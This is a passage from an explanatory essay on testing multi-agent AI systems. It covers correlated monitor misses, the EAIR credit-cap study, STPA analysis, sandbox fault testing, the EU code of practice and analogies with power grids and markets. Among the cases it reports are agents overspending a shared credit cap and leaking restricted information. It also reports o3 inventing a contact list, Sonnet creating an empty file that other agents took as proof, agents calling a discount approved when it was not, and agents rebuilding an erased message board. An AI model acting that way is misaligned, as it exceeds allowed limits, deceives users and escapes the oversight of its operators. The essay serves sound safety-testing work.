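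Nobody can list a dependency they haven't noticed, so testers also need to measure how often parts fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of the same 1,000 planted attacks. If their errors are independent, about 10 attacks, give or take 3, should get past both. If 40 do, that is four times as many, and the correlation between the monitors' errors is 0.33. A tester who gave each monitor a different set of attacks could find the same miss rates but wouldn't learn how many attacks both monitors miss.

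Testers can include human overseers in these measurements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known errors among the requests that people review for approval and counting how many they catch at a realistic workload. Testers could also give the same errors to the automated monitors to see whether people catch what the monitors miss.

Testers should also vary the number of agents, the order in which they contribute and the mix of models, because earlier experiments found that number and order can change a group's results. Groups that mix models from several companies still need to be tested as groups. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, which other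 agents treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

### Permitted credits that exceed a shared cap

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested five simulated business workflows for interaction failures. In one, a customer contacts five AI service agents in turn, including those for support, billing and customer retention. Each agent can give credits up to its own limit, but the company caps total credits at $40 per customer each quarter.

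The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). Each of the ten models exceeded it in 33% to 100% of its six runs. The agents could check the customer's payment history, but when the company put more pressure on them to perform, they checked it less often and gave larger credits. As with the two van chargers on one circuit, testing each agent alone could miss the problem.

The safest model in this test may not be the safest one to use elsewhere, because no model was safest in all five workflows. The models' rankings in different workflows had an average correlation of only 0.36.

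### Searching for unsafe interactions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions before anyone runs the system. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who also helped run the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, developed it from the idea that accidents can result from inadequate control even when no component breaks. Analysts proceed in four steps:

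1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including commands and feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, not give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to do this, such as missing feedback or a false belief about the state of the system.

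In the credit example, the loss is overspending and the dangerous state is a total above $40. The command "issue a credit" is dangerous when other agents have already used the customer's allowance. An agent might still issue one because it hasn't checked the other agents' payments. The analysis identifies the missing control, which is a check of the running total before each payment, and doesn't require an estimate of how often agents will overspend.

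STPA depends on the diagram, so it can miss a connection that the analysts left out. Someone studying OpenAI's evaluation could have drawn the download service only as a source of software, and missed that agents could use it to communicate. Agents also make the third step harder, because a language model can take many more kinds of action than a valve controller.

### What a repair proves

Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose and repair the workflows. One agent examined records of failed runs and proposed changes, another edited the workflow, and a third reviewed the edits. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times with one model.

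None of the 20 runs of the repaired credit workflow exceeded the cap. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. In addition, the original failure rate of 78% came from ten models, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of the repair alone.

Repairing one interaction did not make the whole workflow safe. Across all five repaired workflows, the original type of failure occurred in 3 of 100 runs, all in one workflow where agents passed along information about a customer's discount and sometimes described it as approved when it wasn't. New audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 other findings. On review, the researchers classified 14 as related interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads.

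A hard limit could give a stronger assurance than repeated tests. If payment software rejects every credit that would take the total above $40, and agents have no other way to pay, the cap holds however the agents behave. The company can then test each agent's other behaviour without checking every combination for overspending. Studying parts separately becomes safer when designers restrict how the parts can affect each other, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. This works for a total that software can calculate, but no similar calculation can determine whether a group's business plan is ethical.

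### Running the assembled system

Some interactions appear only when the agents run together. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to test in stages that gradually expose them to more potential harm. Because no single method is reliable enough, they recommend combining simulations, records of real use, comparisons with existing systems and red-teaming.

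The sequel recommends assembling all the agents as the organisation will use them and letting them interact over many rounds in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real operations. Testers should start with a few agents that have limited powers. They should also introduce faults, such as an unavailable agent, a delayed reply, a corrupted result or two tools that contradict each other, and see whether the group contains each fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

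These tests require many runs, because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents and the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. It can also be hard to decide what to include in the system, because agents and their connections may change during use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that simplified simulations leave a wide gap between what testers measure and what happens in deployment.

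Automated tools can search more of the possible behaviour. *FLARE* (2026) describes such a tool for whole groups of agents, but notes that developers often specify how agents should behave only in vague, informal text. This can make it hard to identify which test results are failures, even when a program can generate thousands of tests.

Making a sandbox more realistic can also make it less safe, as the UK test with open internet access showed. Simulated websites and accounts reduce this danger, but agents might behave differently with real ones. Testers can partly manage this trade-off by testing agents in a closed environment first and giving realistic access only to those that pass.

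### What the EU's code of practice asks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of models, not to providers of AI systems as such, but it recognises that a model's effects depend on its surroundings. Model providers should therefore consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the system's architecture, the other software into which a customer may build the model, and the computing power available when it runs.

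Under the code, companies should also look for interaction risks when they identify possible dangers. They consider sources of risk such as a model's capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An appendix to the code also lists a model's tendencies, including collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

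A company that followed the code carefully would therefore have good reason to test groups of agents. But the code still organises assessment around one provider's model. The company must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market, decide whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

A bank that combines agents from three developers may create an interaction that none of the three could foresee. The code encourages developers to cooperate with companies that build on their models, which could help them share information about such problems, but it does not make any one developer responsible for testing the bank's whole system. A breach of a shared $40 credit limit would not count as a systemic risk either, although the same kind of failure could be serious if the limit protected a power grid or a payment network.

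Under the code, companies are expected to carry out lighter evaluations at points they can define by factors such as training computation, user access or the tools available to a model. A developer could improve its practice within the code by adding the number of agents that can communicate to these factors, and repeating its group tests whenever that number grows tenfold.

### How far markets and grids are a guide

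The idea of shared causes of failure probably carries over best from power grids to AI, and it may matter even more there. Overgrown trees threatened several lines in Ohio, but each line had a different load and clearance. Thousands of AI agents, however, can run on the same model with the same instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that one flaw can then appear identically in all of them, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. Copying also makes flaws easier to fix, because a developer can correct every copy at once, while a utility has to trim the trees along each line.

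Cascades also occur among agents, but the models used for power grids need changes to describe them. A disconnected line passes on only the current it was carrying, but an agent can send the same false message to a thousand others, and any of them may correct it. The chance of correction varies widely between workflows. In one that Ma and colleagues tested, agents caught 60 of 96 handoff errors before the errors reached the customer. In another, an agent passed on 70 of 73 improper disclosures of restricted information. A single value of *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, would not describe both workflows.

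Financial markets are a closer guide to how agents respond to one another. But the traders of 2010 influenced each other mostly through orders and prices, while AI agents can also exchange plans, divide up work and give each other false permission to continue. Interrupting agents may therefore be less effective. A five-second pause helped stop the fall in the E-mini market, but after OpenAI erased its agents' first message board, they had another within a day after testing resumed. Fines and the threat of dismissal can restrain human traders but do not directly deter an agent.

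Comparisons with markets and power grids are less useful for understanding dangerous properties that exist only in the whole system. Engineers can usually describe what an electrical transformer does, but an agent can expand what it is able to do by writing new programs or gaining access to new tools. A closer parallel is the "confused deputy" problem in computer security, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that language models are particularly susceptible because they tend to trust requests from other agents. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of 90 runs. The agents had a way to check what that person was allowed to see, but never used it for that purpose.

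Grid engineers also have decades of outage records, while public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already attracted attention. But AI developers can save the state of a group of agents, change one connection and run the group again many times, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with the same traders and a different selling program. OpenAI could, for example, repeat its July evaluation in a closed environment, with and without the shared download service, and count how many agents find another way to communicate.
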